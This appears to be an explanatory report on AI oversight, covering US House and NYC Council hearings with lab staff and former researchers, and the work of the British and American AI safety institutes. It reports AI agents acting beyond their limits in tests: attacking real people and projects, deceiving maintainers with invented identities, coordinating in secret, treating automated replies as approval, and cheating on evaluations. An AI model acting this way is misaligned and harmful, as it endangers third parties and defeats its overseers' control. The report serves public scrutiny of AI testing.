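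Members also made claims that went beyond Graham's. Brecheen said complex attacks could now happen with "little to no human interaction", but Graham had written that a human still had to approve important steps in this attack, such as moving from surveying a target to breaking in. Magaziner called it the first known AI-powered attack "against our country". Graham wrote in his statement that the targets were foreign governments and global companies, but did not say whether any of the companies were American. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who led the hearing, concluded that Anthropic's report confirmed an intentional attack to undermine the United States.

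Graham did not correct these mistakes, which made Anthropic's report look more important. He may simply have wanted to avoid contradicting a chairman. But when Morgan Luttrell of Texas seemed to suggest that the hackers might still be inside Claude, which made the company look insecure, Graham pointed out that nobody had broken into Anthropic itself.

No member asked for the underlying records, the names of the targets or an agency's opinion on who was responsible. Brecheen said that many members felt "really unqualified" to take part in such discussions. Members who feel that way have good reason to call an expert, and even more reason to call a second one with separate evidence.

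### What Graham asked for

Graham wanted Congress to give permanent legal authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests Claude before release under a voluntary agreement. He also wanted formal channels for sharing information about threats, wider use of AI by defenders, and "light-touch" rules under which the largest developers would publish their safety tests. He asked the government to keep restricting China's access to advanced AI chips.

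Of these requests, the espionage campaign is a good argument for sharing information, because hackers whom one lab bans can move to another. It is a weaker argument for testing before release. The hackers succeeded by deceiving Claude and splitting up the work, and a test of what a model can do would not necessarily reveal that it is vulnerable to those tactics.

The argument about chips needs the most additional assumptions. Graham wrote that the hackers had used an American model because export controls had kept China from building equally good ones, and that Anthropic could detect them because they had used an American model. The second claim is persuasive, since a company can watch only its own users. But he did not say whether the hackers had also used Chinese models, and he suggested elsewhere in the statement that they had probably picked Claude for its skill at coding. Export controls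 would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which gives the company a commercial interest in them that no member mentioned.

This argument suited members who opposed President Trump's recent decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, used the campaign to attack that decision. Thanedar asked whether the chips would help China threaten American security, and Graham said they could help Chinese labs train models at least as good at hacking as American ones. Magaziner later asked whether any witness wanted to defend the sale, and none did.

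Representative James Walkinshaw later sent Graham a written question about keeping AI safe in an age of quantum computing. Graham replied with three of the same recommendations and called export controls "the single most important structural safeguard we have".

Ogles promised to contact each witness personally after the hearing and to answer his phone at any hour. He also proposed a working group outside Congress that would report to members. Such a group could be useful, but if it consisted of the same four witnesses, Congress would get regular advice from companies without the public record that a hearing leaves.

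### What the disclosure form leaves out

Before testifying, Graham filled in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*. On it, non-government witnesses must say whom they represent and list any federal grants or contracts from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject. They must also list related payments from foreign governments and say whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

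Graham wrote that he represented Anthropic and that the company had received no federal or foreign government money related to the subject. He volunteered that it had unpaid testing agreements with the American and British governments. He entered "N/A" under fiduciary roles.

The form has no question about shares or stock options, so a witness can complete it honestly without disclosing that his savings depend on his employer's success. Graham's answers don't show whether he owned any part of Anthropic. In his written statement, he cited a company valuation of $183 billion, so even a tiny holding could be worth more than most research grants.

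Witnesses also do not have to disclose agreements that limit what they may say about an employer, or laws that the employer is lobbying for or against. The form covers money only if it is "related to" the hearing's subject. Graham's written statement lists government agencies among Claude's users, but he could leave out any contracts unrelated to cyber threats.

These questions suit a witness from a university or a think tank, whose most likely conflict of interest is a grant, but they don't cover a lab employee's most likely conflict. Members could have asked about it themselves, as Senator Josh Hawley did in 2023 when he questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, but nobody asked Graham.

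### New York threatens subpoenas

Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, had more trouble getting AI companies to attend. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), Meta agreed to take part in late September, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so only after the council threatened to subpoena them. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stayed away even after receiving a subpoena. Menin argued in CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* that if the companies could talk publicly about the threats from their technology and call for regulation, they could answer to the city's residents.

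She had invited the companies' chief executives but, as in Washington, got other people instead. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists Graham, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta. Graham was the only one who ran a testing team; the others worked on policy.

The four testified under oath, as the House witnesses had. An oath discourages lying, but it does not ensure that a witness is well informed, and a witness under oath can still answer "I don't know."

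The bigger difference was who else testified. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Alex Turner had left Google DeepMind in June. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, had testified to a Senate subcommittee the week before. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon came voluntarily and that the council subpoenaed the other two. A subpoena can give a willing witness an answer if a former employer accuses him of breaking a confidentiality agreement.

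The council's hearing was also much longer. It lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. The House subcommittees finished in about two and a half hours, including a break for votes.

### How large is the risk?

Menin asked the company panel to quantify the risk in the worst case. The former researchers also gave the council their views on it.

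| Witness | Position | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic in September 2026 | On the current path, humanity is more likely than not to lose control, and extinction could follow |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | The chance of an AI takeover is roughly one in three |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Formerly at OpenAI | Labs are already poor at noticing when AI goes wrong, and will get much worse |
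| Morgan Dwyer | OpenAI | She does not know, and even 1% would be unacceptable |
| Logan Graham | Anthropic | No figure, but getting AI wrong "has real consequences" |
| Alice Friend | Google | No figure |
| Shane Cahill | Meta | No figure |

Menin concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk, and called their answers "troubling at best". A number would not necessarily have been more informative, because nobody has measured the chance of an AI takeover and there is no agreed way to do it. Coxon's and Turner's figures are personal judgments. They are also estimates of slightly different things, since Coxon's applies only if development continues as it is now.

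The figures still matter because two people who had recently worked on these systems estimated a risk far higher than anyone would accept from an aeroplane, and their former employers did not reply with a lower estimate.

Dwyer's answer gave the council a useful standard that it could apply to OpenAI without settling on a probability. The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* quotes her as saying that developers should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. The council could ask OpenAI to show its case for the model it was training at the time, and then ask an independent expert whether the case was strong.

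Kokotajlo gave a reason to doubt that OpenAI could meet that standard. He reminded the council that the agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer had earned reasonable-looking scores on OpenAI's behaviour tests but had still coordinated in secret. He said OpenAI took days to find out. So at least once, the sort of test a company would use to make its case had been falsely reassuring. This is stronger evidence than any of the percentages because it concerns an actual event that others can investigate.

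Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Menin also asked the companies about a remark by Dwyer's chief executive, Sam Altman, published the day before, that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits. Dwyer answered that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant small harms, but Dwyer's answer did not make clear which risks OpenAI would consider unacceptable.

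Graham was better placed than his fellow company witnesses to say what recent tests had found, but the remarks The Indian Express quotes are general. He said that Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation", that state and local governments had a role, and that the company had to work relentlessly on the science of reducing risks. In December he had given the House a detailed account, with figures, of an incident in which Anthropic caught foreign spies. The New York council was asking instead whether companies like Anthropic could control their own products.

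### What former insiders can and cannot supply

Like the insiders who had testified to the Senate in 2024, the former researchers in New York could describe how people inside the labs worked, which an outsider testing a finished model would not see. Coxon, who had left Anthropic only a month before, said AI now wrote most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore." He also said he had been trying to automate his own job towards the end of his time at Anthropic.

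The most valuable evidence Turner gave the council was about his attempt to stop Google from signing a Pentagon contract that had no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He had sent Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives who, according to Turner, had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. This is one man's account, but he named the people and documents involved, so an investigator could check it much more easily than his one-in-three estimate.

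Former employees cannot supply current data. Coxon's knowledge of Anthropic will soon be out of date, as Kokotajlo's knowledge of OpenAI already was. Kokotajlo, the companies' strongest critic on this point, relied on company evidence, much as Coates had in Washington. His Hugging Face example came from OpenAI's own disclosure, not from anything he had seen at the company.

Resigning doesn't make people neutral either. Coxon was by then a leading campaigner for regulation and told the council that AI development had to slow down. Kokotajlo ran an organisation called the AI Futures Project, and Turner had left Google over a contract he opposed. These commitments don't make them wrong, and all three had given up jobs over their concerns. But researchers who leave a lab feeling reassured are unlikely to volunteer for a hearing or be subpoenaed by a speaker looking for whistleblowers, so the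 council can't learn from these three how many of their former colleagues agree with them.

The New York City Council improved on the Senate's 2024 hearing by hearing both sides on the same day. Members asked Dwyer about reports that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. She said she had not been involved, did not know whether that was the reason, and knew the company had strong policies against retaliation. The council learned little about the firings because OpenAI had sent someone who could not discuss them.

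The two sides also agreed more than their tense exchanges suggest. The Anthropic and OpenAI witnesses said that their most advanced products needed regulation, and Google's Friend supported a comprehensive federal framework. They disagreed most sharply over whether the companies were being careful enough in the meantime. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that the former employees described a reckless culture, while company staff stressed their focus on safety. Graham could have helped settle this by publishing how often Anthropic's engineers review code that Claude has written.

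Turner also challenged the focus on China that had dominated the House hearing ten months earlier. When Menin asked how to balance safety with the technology race against China, Turner replied that China was "not our only potential adversary". He said AI that pursues goals its makers never intended could one day be more powerful than China and would be everyone's enemy. No witness at the House hearing had made that argument. Graham's written statement there mentioned that his team studied models' growing autonomy, but the members asked him about espionage and chips.

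### What the council did next

Menin proposed a package of ten bills before the hearing, so the testimony cannot have been their source, though earlier warnings from the labs and their former staff may have been. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* describes the main proposals. One would ban the sale or use of certain AI models in the city unless a third party has validated them and a human operator can shut them down, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Others would protect whistleblowers, let people sue companies that fail to guard against foreseeable misuse, and give a quarter of any penalty to the person whose complaint led to it.

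The validation bill goes further than anything Graham requested from the House. He wanted the government to make its testing body permanent and companies to publish their results. The council's bill would keep models off the market until they passed an outside check. Coxon supported shutdown switches as a short-term measure but doubted they would be enough, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

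In *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), local socialists in the DSA Tech Action Working Group complained that Menin had given technology bosses a prominent platform to discuss how their own products should be regulated, and then introduced weak bills. They urged residents to testify about police facial recognition, rising electricity bills and algorithms that set prices using personal data. The bosses did not come, and a hearing with 106 speakers had room for other subjects. But the former researchers' warnings about extinction did not address these harms, so a hearing focused on disagreements between former and current insiders could still have neglected them. Ramirez had made a complaint similar to the working group's about the House's choice of experts.

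The bills were still under consideration immediately after the hearing. The whistleblower proposals could do the most to improve the evidence at future hearings, because current employees have more recent knowledge than former ones. Menin had already invited current employees to come forward, confidentially if they preferred. She also said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena against SpaceXAI.

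## The British and American AI safety institutes

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test AI models. The institutes' staff run their own tests on labs' models, often before release, so they can give governments evidence that does not come from the labs' own experiments.

The British and American AI safety institutes began with similar aims and similar agreements with the companies. They still need the lab's permission, and several of their senior people came from labs. By late 2026, the British institute was regularly publishing findings about named American models, and the American one had stopped publishing its research.

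### Britain's institute

The British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that Ian Hogarth took over in June 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. Announcing the second name, ministers said the institute would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech.

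AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff are civil servants who work for a minister. It cannot license or ban a model.

The British AI Safety Institute (AISI) says it hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and began testing models before release. By May 2024, it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the AI labs. It also coordinated the first International AI Safety Report.

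The British institute's main subjects are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Labs' own safety frameworks also emphasise the first two, but the institute's agenda is wider than theirs. Its publications also cover fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, chatbots' answers to voters, and productivity at work.

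Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese AI development, but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A regulator would need the power to punish the same companies that now give the institute access voluntarily.

### America's institute, under three names

The US Commerce Department put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, with Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. That April, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

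On 3 June 2025, the Trump administration replaced the institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* (2025). NIST (2025) announced that CAISI would be the industry's primary point of contact within the government. This role fits awkwardly with testing the industry's models, because it requires the companies' goodwill, which a tester has to be willing to lose.

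CAISI then had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and dropped him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* says he took office and left in under a week. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office, resigned in July. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason.

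Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became CAISI's acting director that month, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). He was apparently still in charge on 8 November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the head of NIST was also acting director and that the center had no permanent director. By then the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

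The American institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, although most of the companies it is supposed to test are American.

### Staff from the labs

Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, was the institute's chief technology officer by May 2024 and in September 2026 became both its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Not all the leaders came from labs. Henry de Zoete, whom Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) names as chief executive, had been Rishi Sunak's adviser on AI.

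In the United States, Christiano had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals. In March 2024, before Raimondo announced his appointment, VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over it. They feared that his links with effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on the risk of human extinction, would compromise the institute's objectivity.

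NDTV mentions reports that the administration forced Burns out because he had worked for Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute. NIST staff, by contrast, worried that Christiano would be too alarmed about AI. Neither reported objection concerned the most obvious risk of hiring from a lab, which is that the new official will go easy on a former employer.

General rules for public servants cover some of the more obvious conflicts of interest. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in an official matter that affects their financial interests, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. An official with a large holding in OpenAI would normally have to sell it or stay out of evaluations of OpenAI's models. Under a separate ethics rule, officials should stay out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year if a reasonable person would question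 their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part.

Britain's Civil Service Management Code requires officials to declare shareholdings that they could use their position to benefit, and to follow instructions about keeping or selling them. For up to two years after leaving, they may need approval to take outside jobs.

Outsiders can't easily check how these rules work in a particular evaluation. For example, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* does not name the people who ran the tests or say whether anyone recused themselves. A one-line disclosure in each report would take little effort and let readers judge for themselves.

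People have also moved from government to the labs. Kelly, who directed the American institute when it signed an agreement with Anthropic, joined Anthropic in 2025. Sunak, whose government founded the British institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that October and said he would give the pay to charity. Nothing suggests that either did Anthropic a favour while in office. Still, officials who know that labs hire people like them have a reason not to antagonise the labs, even if they never take such a job.

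At least in 2023, an institute that did not hire from labs would have had almost no expertise, which was the situation Hogarth found when he arrived. Such an institute might have been more independent in principle, but it would have had to ask the labs how to test their models.

### The Lords' warning

In *Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned that regulatory capture could happen through lobbying, or because officials lacked technical knowledge and came to depend on a narrow pool of private-sector experts. The second route doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. The committee also worried about groupthink.

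The committee wanted safeguards in the department that houses the institute, including outside critics to challenge policy proposals, better technical training for officials, measures of how new rules affect competition, and public consultation on technical standards. It also thought the government had focused too narrowly on the most extreme risks of AI and should pay more attention to the technology's benefits and to more immediate problems such as copyright.

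Some of the British institute's later choices fit this advice. In April 2024, it published the code for Inspect, its testing software, so that academics and small companies could examine its methods and reuse them. It has since explained publicly how it grades tests and reads transcripts.

The institute's conference on frontier safety frameworks fits less well with the committee's specific warning about officials who develop standards with a narrow group. The institute invited AI companies and researchers to this closed event to speed up the design of the frameworks, and circulated its call for papers to those attending. It had good reason to invite the companies, because they know most about what their frameworks can achieve.

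### How an institute tests a lab's model

In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. That August, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

Their first joint tests covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. The institutes tested the models' skills in biology, hacking and software development before release, but both reports came out afterward, so the public could not use the results to argue for a delay. In the Claude tests, the American team used publicly known methods to get past the safeguards it tested in most cases.

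The lab then supplies the model, which can be an early snapshot that may behave differently from the final product. For tests of dangerous skills, the lab can also let the institute switch off the filters that normally block harmful requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute does this to find out the most a model can do. A test with the filters on would instead measure how well the safeguards protect the public.

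Labs also provide technical information. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users, helped CAISI understand the system. CAISI later found two security flaws in the released product. Its staff first thought that attackers could not exploit them, then found a way to combine them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. Outsiders might have missed this without OpenAI's help. However, the public account of CAISI's success comes from OpenAI, which presents it as evidence that voluntary cooperation works.

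Time limits can make a model look less capable than it is. In one British test in late 2026, half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took at least 42 hours. If the institute had stopped each run after a day, it would have recorded those runs as failures. Spending limits have the same effect. AISI found that allowing AI agents more computing power changed how capable they appeared and how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

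The institute usually designs the tests, rather than the lab. The British cyber tests are of two main kinds. In "capture the flag" challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. Outside firms such as Irregular and SpecterOps have helped with some of this work.

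Next the testers read what the model did, because a model that cheats by finding a shortcut can score well on a skill it lacks. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AI companies see at least some of the findings before the public does. When the American institute announced its 2024 agreements, it planned to give the companies feedback on how to make their models safer. Sharing findings early is sensible because publishing a working attack before the company has fixed the problem would help criminals. But the institutes' independence depends largely on whether a company can also remove findings it dislikes. Neither AISI's Mythos Preview post nor its incident report explains who at the companies read a draft or what they could change.

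Finally, the institute may publish a post or technical report, and the lab may include a summary in its system card. A reader who sees only the system card depends on what the lab chose to include.

The institutes' agreements with labs were still voluntary in 2026. The British institute also does research with the companies it tests. It worked with Anthropic on a study of training-data poisoning, expanded a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and started a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. These projects give it access and skills, but a harsh report on a lab now puts joint research at risk as well as the testing agreement.

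### If a lab refuses

An institute has no legal power to make a company hand over an unreleased model. If the company refuses, the institute can wait for the release and test the public version with its safeguards on, as any customer could. It can also tell ministers or the press about the refusal. The embarrassment might persuade a company that advertises its commitment to safety to cooperate. SpaceXAI ignored a subpoena from New York, which suggests that embarrassment would not sway every company.

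The institute does not need the developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. In July 2026, the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. AISI also estimated that recent Chinese open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

Other parts of a government can do more than a safety institute. In June 2026, the American government temporarily blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos. NDTV reports that the government cited national security and lifted the restrictions after nearly three weeks, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had addressed its concerns. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) describes them as export restrictions that followed a dispute involving the Pentagon. Neither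 outlet attributes the decision to CAISI.

CAISI is part of the department that imposed and lifted the restrictions, so "voluntary" may not describe a lab's position well. A company that turns CAISI away might reasonably worry about what Lutnick would do next. That gives CAISI some leverage, but the leverage is unpredictable, and a government could use it against a company it dislikes for political reasons.

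### Checking Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and claimed it was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. The British institute had received early access, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and published its results within about a week.

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran it ten times on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish the attack. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of the ten runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

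Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the range in two of ten runs, and those results don't show which model was better at it. The capture-the-flag scores are also inexact. Digital Watch reports a later comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on expert-level tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. The institute may have changed the tasks or run more attempts for that comparison. Either way, a gap of three or four points between models means little.

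In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls the report an independent analysis that supports Anthropic's claims about finding vulnerabilities. That is mostly right, because the institute chose the tasks and did the scoring, and Anthropic supplied only the model. But the tests used practice targets with a built-in route to success. They did not check whether Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in the software that companies really use, which was the more alarming part of Anthropic's claims.

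AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether well-defended networks were at risk, because its test range had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the office network before reaching that equipment.

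A newer version soon overcame this last limitation, completing all of the institute's attack simulations in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026).

An institute can agree with a lab and still be independent of it, since an honest tester will find that a model is good at hacking if it is. But this result was also easy to publish, because it supported what Anthropic was already telling its customers. The August and September reports are better tests of the institute's independence.

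### The July incident

On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system that was running a routine cyber evaluation. The data was going through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff discovered that an AI agent had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The institute stopped the evaluation within an hour of the alert and published an account on 4 August.

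The evaluation compared two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. The developers' cyber filters were off, and the agents had access to the open internet to download tools. The institute counted 19 actions, across ten runs, that agents took against real people or organisations outside the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
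| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort.

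The attempts failed, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. But it thought that in several cases only an alert human had prevented harm.

The report openly describes the institute's own mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable unless it went beyond its limits. Nobody had told the agents to avoid contacting real people. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live, and nobody noticed the behaviour until three days after it began. The institute had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider.

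Willison was surprised that the institute had not restricted the agents' network access, and thought the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were also off. He is right about the precautions, but the agents' behaviour is more surprising than he suggests, because some of them deceived people even when they had the information needed to solve the task properly.

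OpenAI's account agrees with the institute's on the main facts. OpenAI confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, and accepts that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the filters. It adds that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits. This detail is less favourable to OpenAI's model, because it means the agents had some idea of which targets were allowed. But OpenAI also notes that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

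The institute is part of government, though Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) called it an independent testing firm. Being part of government made the disclosure more awkward, because ministers had to explain why software running on a government system had attacked members of the public. The institute still published within a week, named both suppliers even though it depends on them for access, and planned an outside review by METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals. In October, the institute published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

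### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

The institute then used what it had learned to build a simulated internet, where a model could not hurt anyone. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, the institute tested whether the model would do similar things there, again with the cyber filters off.

GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attacks involved deceiving simulated software developers and slipping harmful code into their projects. The news report doesn't give the number of runs, but the percentages are consistent with 14 and three out of 48. Even with so few runs, the gap would probably not be due to chance.

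Astra often asked for permission first. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Since the lack of a clear refusal might have explained this, the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on targets that were not listed.

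OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, by contrast, reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI recorded 34 of the more serious warnings for Astra across 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

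OpenAI found that the new model broke rules about half as often as the old one, while the institute found that it broke them more than four times as often. These findings can both be right because the tests were different. OpenAI used many varied tasks, fewer than one in a thousand of which produced a serious warning. The institute built one demanding situation from the details of an earlier failure. A model could get better at following rules in ordinary work but worse in the rare cases where breaking them is the most effective way to finish a hard task.

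OpenAI's figures are more useful to someone choosing a coding assistant, but the institute's figures matter more to a government worried about agents attacking third parties. The incidents at Hugging Face and at the institute itself arose in difficult cyber tests, not in everyday work. OpenAI's word "overall" is accurate, but it would reassure an official who had not seen the British result.

OpenAI disclosed that result in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes a section on the institute's evaluation, as Socket describes. On 9 September, six days after publication, the company also qualified its own findings, adding to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

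The institute cautioned that Astra might have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. This could make the figure too high, if the model was less careful because nothing was real, or too low, if it suspected that someone was watching. The institute thought the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, but noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks.

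### The December test

OpenAI continued to give the institute access after the September report, even though the report was critical. On 1 December, the institute published results for GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, again with the safeguards off. This one case does not prove that labs never retaliate against critical reports.

The institute had spent five months building this range, called Zero Energy, and had expected that no model released in 2026 would beat it. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has modern defences and no planted route for an attacker. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's public authority on computer security, helped review the design.

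GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but took longer and cost $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Engadget reported in its headline that GPT-6.2 Astra needed five hours, but only its fastest run was that short.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats from the institute's report. No human or AI defenders responded to the attack, the network was smaller and simpler than a real company's, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems more easily than the designers intended. This was the second time in five months that a configuration error had affected an important British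 result. The institute disclosed both errors, but an outsider should probably check the set-up before such tests begin.

OpenAI had already reached a similar conclusion about Astra. In September, its *Path to Astra* reported that, based on the company's own investigation, the model met OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. As with Mythos Preview, the lab announced the dangerous capability first, and the institute supported the finding with separate evidence.

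The institute and the labs have mostly agreed on capabilities, and there is little sign that the institute exaggerated to support the labs' warnings. Its forecasts have instead underestimated capabilities. The Decoder reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber skills were doubling every eight months, shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then saw two models exceed the faster trend. Zero Energy was another underestimate. The larger disagreement, over Astra, was about how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm.

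The government acted immediately on the December result. The National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to reassess their defences and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The evidence behind the advice came from a government test, for which a lab had supplied only the models.

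### Why the American results stopped

CAISI's public assessments in 2026 included reports on three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. These reports were useful, but the models came from competitors of the American labs that CAISI worked with. NDTV noted in July that the agency had revealed little about how it evaluated models.

The centre then stopped publishing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. According to two anonymous former officials cited in an Associated Press story on ABC News, the White House later asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

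Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to President Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. Nobody has produced an example of an altered result. But without publications, outsiders could not detect one or compare CAISSI's view of a model with the lab's own, as the British reports on Astra allow them to do.

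The labs do not appear to have wanted a weak institute. OpenAI asked policymakers to give it more money and support, and Anthropic's Logan Graham had asked Congress in 2025 to make it permanent. Their reasons may be partly selfish, since a respected federal tester could help them argue against stricter state laws. Even so, low funding and political disputes seem to explain the institute's decline better than industry pressure does.

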